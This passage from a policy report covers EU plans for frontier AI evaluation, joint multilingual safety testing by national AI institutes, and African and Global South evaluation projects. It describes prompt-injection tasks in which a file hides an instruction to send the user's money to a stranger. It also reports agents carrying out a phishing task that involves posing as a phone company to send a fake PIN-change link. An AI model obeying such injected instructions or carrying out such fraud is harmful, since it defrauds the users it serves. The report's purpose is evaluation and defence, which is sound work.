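The way applicants are scored could decide who enters the market. If past work on unreleased models counted heavily, METR and Apollo Research would do well, while a new group in Lisbon would struggle to gain the experience it needed to qualify. A practical examination, in which all applicants evaluated the same model with known weaknesses, would be fairer to newcomers and would also test whether established evaluators are as good as their reputations.

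The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) linked these requirements to evaluations under the Code of Practice. They would therefore not automatically apply to the Commission's own contractors, although contractors can face the same conflicts. FAR.AI and SecureBio also work with developers, and either might help the Commission check a model that the evaluator had already tested for its developer. SecureBio would also have reason not to upset a company that gives it access to models.

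The AI Office has done less on embedded assessors. On 27 November it invited experts to a workshop in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what access these assessors need, how long they should stay, and when a developer may delay or redact their findings. It also raises the possibility of public grades for assessors, perhaps awarded by the AI Office. Grades could help regulators in other countries decide whose reports to trust, but they might also strengthen the position of the few organisations that have already done this work.

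Hungary wants to go further. In October its government published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts who could join a developer while it was building and testing a model, assess the risks, and slow or stop the project if they judged it dangerous. Bede (2026) reports in *Tanács Zoltán* that Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December. Tanács noted that Anthropic's chief executive had also called for outside experts during development, but argued that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough.

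FAST would close the gap in the Act's coverage of models that have not yet reached the market. Because the Act leaves that gap, FAST would probably need new legislation, and enforcing an order to stop training in California would be much harder than banning a sale in Europe. Even with the legal power, the team would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as everyone else. An American order against sharing a model with foreign nationals could also deny the team access to it.

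The most definite commitment is in the European Commission's July action plan. The Commission acknowledges that most leading evaluators of unreleased models are outside the EU and says it is urgent to have some of this expertise and infrastructure inside. It promises to support an "EU evaluation capacity" in 2027 but gives no funding figure. This capacity must cover cybersecurity and could also cover fields such as biology.

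This new body would give developers a European evaluator to choose under the Code and send the AI Office early warnings. It would not certify that a model complies with the law. The Commission plans to set it up through a call for proposals. Depending on the call's conditions, an American evaluator might win by opening a Brussels office while keeping its senior staff in San Francisco.

### Whether the EU is buying capacity or renting it

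The main argument that the tender leaves the EU dependent concerns the weapons lot. Most of the people who know how to design these tests work for American and British organisations, and they can take that knowledge with them when the contract ends. American export controls could also stop SecureBio from sharing findings about how to make a pathogen.

Ready-made tests add to the problem. SecureBio's contributions include its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory work. Leading models outscored most expert virologists on it in 2025, so it may not show how much more dangerous the newest models are. The Commission will need harder tests every year or two, and will have to pay the same people again unless someone in Europe learns to write them.

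On the other hand, the Commission's standard service contracts usually give the EU ownership of newly created work and a licence to use material that the contractor already had. The Commission could therefore run tests developed under a contract on later models, or hire a different organisation to do so. The reporting template should also make it easier to change contractors, because the next one would know what the AI Office expects.

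Owning tests also lets the Commission apply its own standards. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to a model is not enough if developers still define what counts as safe and what they must disclose. When GPT-6 Astra refused a task in some ability tests, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success and so treated the model as capable. That was cautious, but another company might count refusals as failures and report that its model is much less capable. If the AI Office scored refusals the same way for every developer, it could compare their models fairly.

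Suppose FAR.AI and SecureBio had to stop work in 2028. The AI Office would still have the tests, the software and its legal right of access, which is far better than relying on a published system card. SaferAI in Paris could continue the risk modelling. But if a new model produced a strange result on a virology question, the AI Office might have no one who could tell whether the model was dangerous or the question was badly written.

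The tender is therefore likely to give the AI Office more tools than skill. Its staff would also gain skill if they helped write the tests and ran some evaluations themselves, and the workshops at least let them meet the contractors. The more serious danger may be that those staff later leave. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter quotes Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament, warning that member states were losing technical experts to better-paying technology companies.

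When only the Commission and its contractors can read a test, developers cannot train a model on the answers, but other European evaluators also cannot learn from the test or find mistakes in it. Research grants can reach more groups, and the EU's research database, CORDIS, lists a call for new methods and benchmarks to assess general-purpose models.

### Changing the terms of the contracts

The simplest change would be for the Commission to withhold part of the final payment until AI Office staff had run a full evaluation without the contractor's help, including writing some new questions and explaining an unexpected result. Written instructions alone would not count as a handover. The condition could apply to contractors from any country, so the Commission could still hire the best available.

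It could also require each technical group to include an EU organisation with real responsibility for designing tests. A minimum budget share would be easier to enforce but would do little at the current scale. If EU members had to receive 30 percent of the €1.8 million weapons lot, they would get €540,000 over three years, or €180,000 a year, which pays for about one specialist at the cost assumed above.

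The Commission could go further and admit only organisations based in and controlled from the EU, as it already does in some cybersecurity funding calls. For the weapons lot, such a rule would have excluded five of the six members, and the remaining one specialises in governance and risk modelling. The AI Office needed tests in time for enforcement in 2026, so excluding FAR.AI and SecureBio would probably have given it worse tests or none. The argument for restricting bidders will be stronger in 2029 if these contracts have trained Europeans who can compete for the next ones.

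Conflicts of interest need a separate condition, because moving a contract to Paris would not remove them. The Commission could bar a contractor from checking any model it had evaluated for the developer in the past year, but there are so few specialists that a strict ban might leave nobody to do the work. A more practical rule would let contractors with a conflict help write the tests but require someone else to run the evaluation and interpret the result.

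Longer contracts would also help smaller organisations. A European group may hesitate to hire a biologist and train them to test models if its funding could end after three years. The 2027 evaluation capacity could offer steadier work, funded by a basic public grant and fees from developers that need an outside evaluator under the Code. To keep those fees from influencing the results, the AI Office could collect the money and assign the evaluator itself. The Commission could also publish each private test once it became too easy for models, so that evaluators elsewhere could study its questions and scoring.

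## Joint testing by national AI institutes and the Global South network

Governments can also share evaluation work instead of hiring contractors. Ten AI institutes have tried this through an international network, which they launched in San Francisco in November 2024. They come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) promised a new phase of cooperation on AI safety.

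A year later the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a closer focus on the science of measurement. Britain became coordinator at the same time, and the membership did not change.

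Kenya is the network's only African member and the only one without a high-income economy. Its part in the joint tests is therefore useful evidence of whether this kind of cooperation produces new evaluators or mainly helps existing ones.

### What the institutes tested together

The network has published three joint exercises.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | General ability | Safeguards in different languages | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
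| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks; two unnamed open models for hacking |
| Languages | Up to 14 | 10 | 9 for fraud and leaks |
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Who ran models | The three leads | The three leads and Australia | The two leads, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office |

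The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise as a proof of concept. The American institute ran a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, and Meta's Llama model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Adan and colleagues found no record of an African role in that analysis.

The second exercise depended much more on people who spoke the languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts were requests for help with crimes, privacy breaches or copyright violations, or attempts to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards. Singapore's institute ran them on both models using Moonshot, its own testing platform.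 A third model scored the answers, and institute staff then scored them again by hand.

On average, the human reviewers accepted 85 percent of one model's answers and 74 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, especially against attempts to trick the models, although the English answers did worse on privacy.

Translation alone did not make the prompts suitable everywhere. Canadian reviewers objected to one about the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* because the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Helping someone copy it would be illegal in some countries but not in Canada.

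In the third exercise the models acted as agents, choosing and using software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the part on fraud and leaks, which had 156 tasks in each language, all with simulated tools. In some tasks the user openly asks for something harmful, and the agent should refuse. In others the user makes a harmless request, such as reading a file, but the file contains a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if it does what the user asked and ignores the hidden instruction, and fails if it refuses the harmless request.

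The larger model passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23 percent. These figures mix safety with competence. Canadian analysts found that agents working in Farsi often failed to carry out hidden instructions because they could not operate the translated tools. The analysts expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

Britain led the joint testing on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on 119 tasks from two benchmarks to see how test settings affect results. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, for example, produced almost no extra successes. The United States did not take part, although the group used an American version of one of the benchmarks.

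Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise as of October 2026. The network has since concentrated on written guidance. At a meeting in San Diego in 2025, its members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They finished their first best-practice document around the time of a meeting in Seoul in 2026, and AISI promises more guidance, particularly on agents, in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Written guidance can reach evaluators outside the institutes, but it doesn't give them the practice that participants get from a joint exercise.

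### Who controlled the tests

Adan and colleagues developed a framework for analysing this kind of shared work. They call it PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power covers design authority and infrastructure authority, and the framework divides design authority into framework authority and content authority. Institutes with framework authority decide what counts as harm and how to score the answers, while those with content authority contribute tasks, data or languages but follow rules set by others.

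Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets its resources, including how long it can keep them and who can take them away. Adequacy means that the test is rigorous and suits the places it is meant to describe. Independence is the evaluator's ability to choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work without anyone else's approval.

The two kinds of power combine into four arrangements.

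| | Others control the infrastructure | The evaluator controls the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| **The evaluator controls the design** | Dependent innovation | Constrained independence (limited mainly by money or staff) |
| **Others control the design** | Extractive collaboration | Execution without design |

Three of these arrangements appear among twelve African projects that Adan and colleagues studied. The fourth, running tests that others designed, appears only in the joint exercises. In 2025, for instance, the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests that other institutes had designed.

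The framework's main weakness is that it defines independence partly by the ability to run tests, so an evaluator without infrastructure will almost automatically score poorly on independence, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. "Extractive" is also a harsh word for work that institutes joined voluntarily and that credited their staff as authors. The framework is more useful for recording who did what.

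Adan and colleagues made 29 such records, one for each institute in each exercise (the United States was absent from the third). Seven of them are nearly empty because the report on the first exercise names only its leads. The other 22 show in which exercises each institute led, ran models or designed something new (a dash means that the records show none):

| Institute | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
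|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | All three | All three | All three |
| United Kingdom | All three | All three | All three |
| United States | First | First | First |
| Japan | Second | Second | Second |
| Australia | – | Second and third | Second and third |
| France | – | Third | Second and third |
| South Korea | – | Third | Third |
| EU AI Office | – | Third | – |
| Canada | – | – | – |
| Kenya | – | – | Third |

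Singapore and the United Kingdom hold six of the eight lead roles. The table may omit one lead role for Japan. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* lists Japan as a third lead of the July 2025 exercise, while Seah and colleagues list only Singapore and the United Kingdom.

Control within the network is concentrated differently from control over frontier models. Singapore has no leading developer but could lead or help lead every exercise, partly because most of the tested models were open and nobody in Washington or California had to approve the tests. Britain's lead role in the network does not protect its institute from losing early access to unreleased models again.

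### Kenya's part and Canada's

In the second exercise, Kenyan staff scored the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. They caught mistakes in both the automated scores and the models' answers. One answer began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"), but the automated scorer did not count it as a refusal. Another answer contained both a refusal to reveal a secret word and the word itself.

Kenya did more in the third exercise, where its staff wrote ten new fraud tasks and the simulated tools for them. In one task, the agent must pose as customer service for Safaricom, a Kenyan phone company, and send a customer a fake link for changing the PIN of their M-Pesa mobile money account. In another, it must provide a sales agent's instructions for paying through a code dialled on a phone. The institutes adapted the exercise's other tasks from public benchmarks.

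Kenya's Safaricom task, based on a scam that Kenyans knew well, also helped test safeguards for Indian users. When Canadian analysts tried the task in Telugu, a language of southern India, both agents carried it out, although both had refused it in English. For the Hindi version, Singapore's staff replaced Safaricom and M-Pesa with the Indian company Airtel and its payment service.

Kenya's staff also translated all the tasks into Kiswahili, scored the results and helped analyse records from the hacking tests. They found that the larger agent passed 51 percent of the Kiswahili tasks and the smaller one 20 percent. The smaller agent refused none of the 29 openly malicious requests involving sensitive information.

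But Kenya's ten tasks made up only about 13 percent of the 77 fraud tasks and 6 percent of all 156. Singapore ran them, wrote the scoring guide and led the analysis. Adan and colleagues count Australia, France, Kenya and South Korea as the four institutes that contributed substantially to the design without leading the exercise. Kenya is the only one of the four with no record of running a model.

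A shortage of computing power probably does not fully explain this. In the Kiswahili tests, each agent attempted each task once, for a total of 312 runs. The hacking tests were far larger, with ten attempts per model at each of 119 tasks. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text), for a maximum of almost 3 billion tokens per model. Kenya might have needed a lot of help to run the hacking tests, but the Kiswahili tests would have required modest computing power, an account with the closed model's developer and some training in Singapore's software.

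Adan and colleagues compare Canada with Kenya to show that national wealth does not determine who runs the tests. Canada is rich, but like Kenya it contributed translation, scoring and analysis, and they found no record of it running a model in any exercise.

Their records, however, list only Cantonese and Farsi for Canada, although Canadian staff also handled Telugu in the second and third exercises. In the third, they also tried a small safety filter, Granite Guardian, on the Farsi and Telugu prompts. It flagged at least 96 percent of them as harmful in each language and category. This high rate is partly a weakness, because 50 of the 79 tasks on sensitive information begin with a harmless request from the user, and a filter that blocked nearly all of these requests would make an assistant useless.

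Adan and colleagues code an institute as having run models if it ran "its own tests, repeats or variations". Canada's test of the filter seems to qualify. If so, Kenya is the only member that never ran a model in these exercises, and also the only one that is not rich. The comparison with Canada then no longer shows that wealth is irrelevant, though it doesn't show that wealth is decisive either, since the filter is small enough to run on a good laptop.

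The records also don't show whether either country wanted a different role. Canada may have preferred to specialise in languages. Kenya's institute may have decided that its few staff should write tasks that nobody else could, or it may have asked to run tests and been turned down. Published reports tend to describe the leads' work in the most detail, so a dash in the table may mean only that nobody recorded the work. Adan and colleagues plan to interview participants about how they agreed on their roles.

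### How well automated scoring worked

In both later exercises, the institutes compared human scores with automated ones, because scoring by hand is slow and evaluators increasingly want to test models on thousands of tasks. If a model could score answers reliably in every language, testing would depend less on local speakers.

In the second exercise, the automated scorer disagreed with the human reviewers on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 percent, followed by Telugu at 15 percent. Agents were harder to score, and in the third exercise one scorer disagreed with humans on 15 to 36 percent of results, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Seah and colleagues report that disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most categories.

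The chapters that individual institutes wrote about their languages give more detail. The table shows the percentage of results on which each scorer disagreed with human reviewers.

| Language | Fraud, first scorer | Fraud, second scorer | Leaks, first scorer | Leaks, second scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 16 | 20 | 34 |
| French | 10 | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Korean | 9 | 16 | 25 | 28 |
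| Hindi | 27 | 44 | 25 | 52 |
| Kiswahili | 30 | 38 | 45 | 45 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 34 | 45 | 52 | 65 |

For Telugu, the Canadian analysts found disagreement of 35 to 40 percent with both scorers.

Some of these numbers do not fit the overall range. The second scorer's two Hindi figures average about 48 percent, and Mandarin looks worse than any of the three languages that Seah and colleagues single out. One likely reason is that the overall figures exclude results that the human reviewers could not classify, while the Australian chapter on Mandarin attributes some of its disagreement to such cases. The order of the languages is therefore uncertain, but it is much clearer that the scorers did worse in Hindi, Kiswahili and Mandarin than in English, French or Korean.

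With this much disagreement, an automated result is almost meaningless on its own. In Kiswahili, the human reviewers passed about 35 percent of results, and the automated scorers disagreed with them on about 40 percent of results. Depending on which results the scorers got wrong, the automated pass rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 75 percent.

The automated scorers' errors usually made the agents look safer than they were. For example, some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user a question. Human reviewers counted this as a failure because the agent had already started to help, but the automated scorers sometimes passed it because the agent had not finished. In Mandarin, however, both automated scorers were stricter than the human reviewers.

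Adan and colleagues report that the scoring tools worked worst in the languages of the participants with the least control over the tools. They do not claim a causal link, and the pattern itself is doubtful. Singapore had the most control in that part of the exercise, and its staff handled Hindi. In the second exercise, the scorer did worst in Japanese, although Japan was one of the leads. Its results differed from those of Kenyan reviewers on at most 5 percent of Kiswahili answers.

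A simpler explanation is that the scorers themselves are limited. The second scorer's developer claims support only for English. Unclear answers also made scoring harder. On the Kiswahili fraud tasks, the scorers disagreed with reviewers on about 20 percent of the larger agent's results but 40 to 53 percent of the smaller agent's, which were often incomplete or ambiguous.

This evidence supports involving more countries, but mainly because they can supply skilled reviewers, and Singapore could have hired those reviewers itself. The Safaricom task is a stronger argument for including Kenya's institute.

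### Sharing control or dividing the labour

Adan and colleagues propose five conditions for future joint tests and judge how well the July 2025 exercise met each of them for Kenya.

| Condition | Kenya in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one type of harm or family of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met: Kenya wrote tasks but did not set the scoring |
| Each participant gets model access and computing power directly | Not met |
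| The terms of access are in writing, last several years and are known to all participants | No public evidence |
| Tasks reflect the risks in participants' countries, and someone checks automated scoring in each language | Partly met: Kenya added local risks, but scoring in Kiswahili was unreliable |
| Participants may publish separately and go on using the data and tools | Partly met: Kenyan staff were co-authors, but had no documented right to rerun the tests |

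The strongest objection to the first two conditions is that specialisation works. The British institute knows a great deal about hacking tests, Kenya's knows about local fraud, and they might achieve less if each had to do everything. Running all the languages on one platform also made the results easier to compare, because differences between institutes' software could not explain why an agent might do worse in Korean than in French.

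Applying the first condition literally could also make the results less reliable. If nine participants split 156 tasks equally, each would lead about 17, and a single answer would change the pass rate on its share by about six percentage points. Seah and colleagues already considered 156 tasks per language too few for firm statistical conclusions.

The third exercise also provides evidence for sharing control. France's institute noticed that the standard instructions required the automated scorer to identify the type of each task, although the organisers already knew it. The institute wrote simpler instructions, added a question about whether the tools had failed, and tried these changes on a model it ran itself. South Korea's institute varied the randomness of a model's answers and found that this made no significant difference to safety. Institutes that only label someone else's results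 have fewer chances to find such problems or rule them out.

Specialisation can also become permanent. An institute that never runs a test doesn't learn to notice when the software has failed, so the organisers of the next exercise will again have good reason to give the testing to someone else.

A right to run tests would deal with this better than a duty. Canada could decline if it preferred to concentrate on languages, and Kenya could accept if it wanted the experience. This would cost little for tests like the Kiswahili ones. The lead could still run every language on its own platform, and each participant could repeat a sample of perhaps 30 tasks to check the lead's results. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia similarly repeated tests in Japanese and Mandarin to see whether a different computing setup affected the results.

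Members could also take turns leading. In the next exercise, Kenya might lead a set of tasks on mobile money fraud, writing the scoring rules and running the Kiswahili version, with Singapore's staff available to help. This would avoid splitting one exercise into nine small pieces.

The remaining three conditions conflict much less with specialisation. Writing down the terms of access requires almost no resources. Checking the automated scorer in each language is necessary whoever runs the models. The network has partly met the last condition, because Singapore's institute published the second exercise's prompts and measures along with Moonshot. Anyone in Nairobi with a suitable computer can repeat those tests on the same open models, or on newer ones, without asking permission. However, developers can train their models on published tests.

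The five conditions could provide Kenya with staff who know how to use access to an unreleased frontier model if a developer or a treaty ever granted it, but none of the conditions would secure that access.

### The Global South network

India has an AI institute but does not belong to the international network, so Singapore and Canada did the work on Hindi and Telugu. Hindi alone has about 600 million speakers, so India's absence leaves a large gap in a programme for testing models across languages.

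Research and civil society organisations, not governments, founded the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in India on 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) names as members Digital Futures Lab, the Global Center for AI Governance, Brazil's ITS Rio, the International Innovation Corps and a responsible AI centre at the university IIT Madras. Other members come from Asia, Africa and Latin America.

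Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that many countries in the Global South are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. Civil society groups could fill part of the gap because they work close to where people use AI and can see harms that laboratory tests miss.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave a health example at the launch. The words a pregnant woman might use to say her waters have broken can translate literally as "thrown away water". An AI system that translated the words correctly could still fail to recognise an emergency.

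The founders announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project among the partners;
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents;
- guidance for governments that buy AI;
- better evaluation methods, including ways to study effects on jobs in the Global South;
- tests of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers.

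Most of this work is closer to auditing systems in use than to evaluating frontier models, so it depends less on early access. The guidance for buyers could also give the test results some force. A health ministry could refuse to buy an assistant that failed the network's tests, much as Japan's government asks its suppliers for evidence of testing. At the launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant complained that there is otherwise "no penalty of not being safe".

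The network also has support from India's government. Abhishek Singh of the government's India AI Mission linked the network to the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, in which AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to work on benchmarks in more languages. Evaluators could use those data to decide which languages and tasks to test first. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies would decide what the data include.

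Under the PAAI framework, the network's members have design authority because they choose which harms to study. They probably have less control over infrastructure. At the launch, Microsoft promised investment in infrastructure and shared data, which would help, but under Adan and colleagues' coding rules, resources that a company can withdraw give an evaluator only partial control. Members could reduce this dependence by using open models and public money as much as possible.

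Kenya connects the two networks. At the launch, its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, called the new network "timely but also late". In his view, the "global north" of AI consists of only "two countries and a few companies". By that description, Canada and France, like Kenya, have to persuade others to let them test the most advanced models.

Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the centre at IIT Madras, warned that several AI safety networks were starting at the same time, including others in Africa and China. He wanted them to coordinate and focus on problems that no country can solve alone. Automated scoring would be a good place to start. The centre could recruit Hindi and Telugu speakers to check the automated scores before the institutes' next exercise on agents, and in return the institutes could let the centre run the Hindi and Telugu tests itself.

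## Evaluation projects in Africa and audits across the Global South

Universities, start-ups and volunteer networks also evaluate AI in lower-income countries, without going through a national institute. Because they choose their own subjects, their work shows what a local team can do and what holds it back more clearly than Kenya's part in the joint tests does. In one study of this work, Adan and colleagues conclude that African evaluators lack control over the computing power, models and money they depend on. In another, Eticas, an auditing organisation founded in Spain, argues instead that hardly anyone requires or pays for evaluations.

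### Twelve projects in Africa

Adan and colleagues searched academic databases, policy reports and code repositories for evaluations from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, assessed 47 in detail and kept twelve projects. To be included, a project had to evaluate something identifiable, concern African languages, institutions or users, and have enough public documentation for the team to apply at least half of its PAAI framework. Three researchers rated every project separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed.

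They rated independence on four levels. A team has no independence if it has no documented control over choosing what to test, running the tests or publishing the results. It has minimal independence if it contributes content but cannot run or continue the evaluation. It has partial independence if it controls design and publication but relies on resources that someone else can withdraw. It has high independence if it also controls the running of the tests and is limited only by its own resources.

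| Project | What the team did | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the resources | African team's independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test in ten languages | Kenya scored Kiswahili answers | Others | Others | None |
| Joint test of agents | Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura | Translated two English benchmarks into six languages | African team | Others | Partial |
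| AfroBench | Combined 22 datasets covering 64 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| IrokoBench | Translated three sets of tasks into 17 languages | African team | Others | Partial |
| InkubaLM | Built a small language model and tested it on six tasks | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI | Measured how much speech data a model needs | African team | African team | High |
| SAfriSenti | Labelled over 115,000 tweets by sentiment and tested models on them | African team | African team | High |
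| Qhala | Criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark | African team | None used | Critique only |
| Rwandan review | Reviewed studies of AI in African universities | African team | None used | Analysis only |
| Georgia Tech and Google | Tested medical models on African herbal remedies | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| Barcelona ultrasound | Tested a Spanish model on African scans | Others | Others | Not assessed |

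All twelve relied on temporary support, such as a grant or a company's free credits. None of the benchmarking projects reports access to a proprietary model before its release, so their findings came too late to influence the release decision.

### Sunbird AI's speech tests

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, wanted to know how much recorded speech a team needs before speech recognition works in an African language. For *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?*, Akera, Nafula and colleagues (2025) trained separate copies of Whisper, OpenAI's open speech model, on between 1 and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's main language. They tested every copy on the same 1,000 recordings.

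The original model had a word error rate of 44 percent. Training on 50 hours of speech cut this to 12.5 percent, 200 hours to 9.8 percent and the full 1,400 hours to 7.1 percent. The team also trained a model on 270 hours of Kikuyu, a Kenyan language, and examined the 2,187 recordings with error rates of at least 40 percent. In 39 percent of these, the transcript used as the correct answer was noisy or unclear, so some of the measured error came from the test rather than the model.

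The project needed little computing power. The Kinyarwanda training runs took about 86 hours on a high-end graphics processor (GPU), and the tests took another 27. Adan and colleagues report about 20 hours, but that covers only the longest single run. Dias writes in *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a report for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, that the most powerful GPU options on Google's cloud cost about $64,000 a month. Even at that rate, the total of about 113 hours would cost about $10,000.

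Adan and colleagues credit a Hewlett Foundation grant that gave the funder no say in the design. The Sunbird paper doesn't name a funder. The choice of model probably mattered at least as much as the grant. Anyone can download Whisper, so OpenAI could not withdraw it during the study. With a closed model, the same grant would not have protected Sunbird from losing access.

The results will also need updating as new models come out. *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compared models in six languages. One model barely improved beyond 150 hours of speech, while another kept improving up to 300 hours in five languages but got worse in Swahili. A grant for a single study doesn't pay a team to repeat its tests on each new model.

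### Uhura and company credits

For the Uhura project, Masakhane, a grassroots network of researchers on African languages, recruited professional translators for two English benchmarks, one of school science questions and the other of questions that invite common false beliefs. *Uhura* (Bayes, Azime and colleagues, 2024) reports results in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The project tested closed models and had to rely on the companies that own them.

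| Model (2024) | Science questions, English | Science questions, average of six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 94.9% | 77.0% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.9% | 73.8% |
| Google Gemma 2 (27B) | 95.0% | 42.9% |

These models are now old, but the results show how misleading an English score can be. Gemma matched GPT-4o in English but scored about 28 percent in Yoruba, barely better than guessing among four answers.

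The translators also found questions that made little sense for their readers. One asks which resource Nevada has led the United States in producing since 1961, and another asks what happens if you fly the American flag at night. A third refers to Africa as a country. A model may get the Nevada question wrong in Hausa only because its Hausa data contain little about Nevada, and that error would not indicate how well it would answer a question about crops in Kano.

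Adan and colleagues classify Uhura's design as African-led. That is generous, because OpenAI supported the development of the datasets and provided free credits, and three of the 14 authors worked there. Bayes and colleagues also thank other OpenAI staff for discussions that "helped shape our research direction". If Adan and colleagues counted the design as shared, their rules would place Uhura in the group they call extractive collaboration. There is no sign that OpenAI influenced the scores, and other researchers can check them because the questions are public, though the licence allows only non-commercial use.

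In December 2025, Adan and colleagues found that companies offered credits on short terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle awarded them for one project at a time, and Amazon's ran in 12-month cycles. Google's expired at the end of each cycle, and researchers then had to compete for more. No programme renewed automatically, and none of the companies disclosed its rules on what researchers could publish. IrokoBench combined support from five sources, each with its own application.

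If a company releases a new model a month after a team's credits run out, the team cannot tell whether the model is safer in Hausa than the last one. Researchers who hope for more credits might also avoid tests that would embarrass the company. Adan and colleagues consider this a risk but report no case of a company withdrawing credits because of a finding.

### African scans, Spanish analysis

In the ultrasound study, African hospitals supplied the data, and researchers in Barcelona designed the tests and ran the model. The model identifies the part of the fetus shown in a scan, which helps staff take the right images for spotting abnormalities. Sendra-Balcells, Campello and colleagues trained it on scans from 1,792 patients in Spain (*Generalisability of fetal ultrasound deep learning models to low-resource imaging settings*, 2023). They then tested it on scans from Denmark and from 25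 patients each in Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Malawi and Uganda.

The Spanish model worked well in Denmark but less reliably at the African sites, which mostly used cheaper scanners. The researchers then retrained its last four layers on scans from four to six patients per site. This was enough to raise performance above 98 percent everywhere, on a measure where guessing scores 50 percent and a perfect model scores 100 percent.

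The team did all this on one consumer graphics card, so a lack of hardware did not exclude African hospitals from the work. Adan and colleagues attribute the division of work to a shortage of expertise, institutional capacity and authority at the African sites. Some expertise was available in Africa, since the co-authors' affiliations include a medical imaging group at Nile University in Egypt and a company's research department in Cairo. These two groups could perhaps have led some of the analysis if the project had given them that role.

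*Fetal biometry and amniotic fluid volume assessment end-to-end automation using Deep Learning* describes a different arrangement, in which models were built mainly on 172,293 Moroccan images and then tested on 172 patients at four health centres in Morocco. It is not among the twelve projects, which Adan and colleagues present as a sample of visible work rather than a census.

### Why local test design gave only partial independence

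Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench and InkubaLM support Adan and colleagues' finding that local control of design alone gave teams at most partial independence. In all four projects, African researchers chose the tasks, but a company could cut off the computing power or the models.

The ceiling at "partial" that Adan and colleagues present as a finding from their cases also comes from their rating scale. Their definition of independence already includes the ability to run tests, and the scale rates a team "partial" if it controls design and publication but relies on resources that someone can withdraw, whatever it tests or publishes.

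The finding therefore shows how common this dependence is among the twelve projects, but not that it changed anyone's work. To show that, researchers would have to rate each team's independence by whether it tested the models it wanted to, repeated the tests on later versions and published results the provider disliked. Uhura might rate well on publishing results but poorly on repeating tests.

The ratings for control over resources have another problem. Adan and colleagues have a rule that company credits give a project partial control. They applied it to InkubaLM, which ran on free Microsoft credits, but rated Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench as having no control. This may be because InkubaLM's makers owned the model they tested. If all four projects had the same rating, the group they call "dependent innovation" would contain only the two projects that ran no models.

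Sunbird, SAfriSenti and InkubaLM, the three projects with the most control, mainly tested models that their own teams had built or adapted. This research is valuable, but most of it is not third-party evaluation. None of the twelve projects both had high independence and tested another organisation's closed model, which is what frontier evaluators usually do.

### How Eticas counted audits

Eticas studied systems that governments, hospitals and companies already use or are about to use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, count fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or ten to fifteen by the strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone.

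Galdon Clavell and Magaard define an audit as a structured, independent assessment of a specific system's training data, behaviour or effects, with documented findings. They exclude journalism, campaigning, policy surveys and studies of whether a country is ready for AI. They include second-party audits, usually commissioned by an organisation connected with the system, and third-party audits by people with no such connection.

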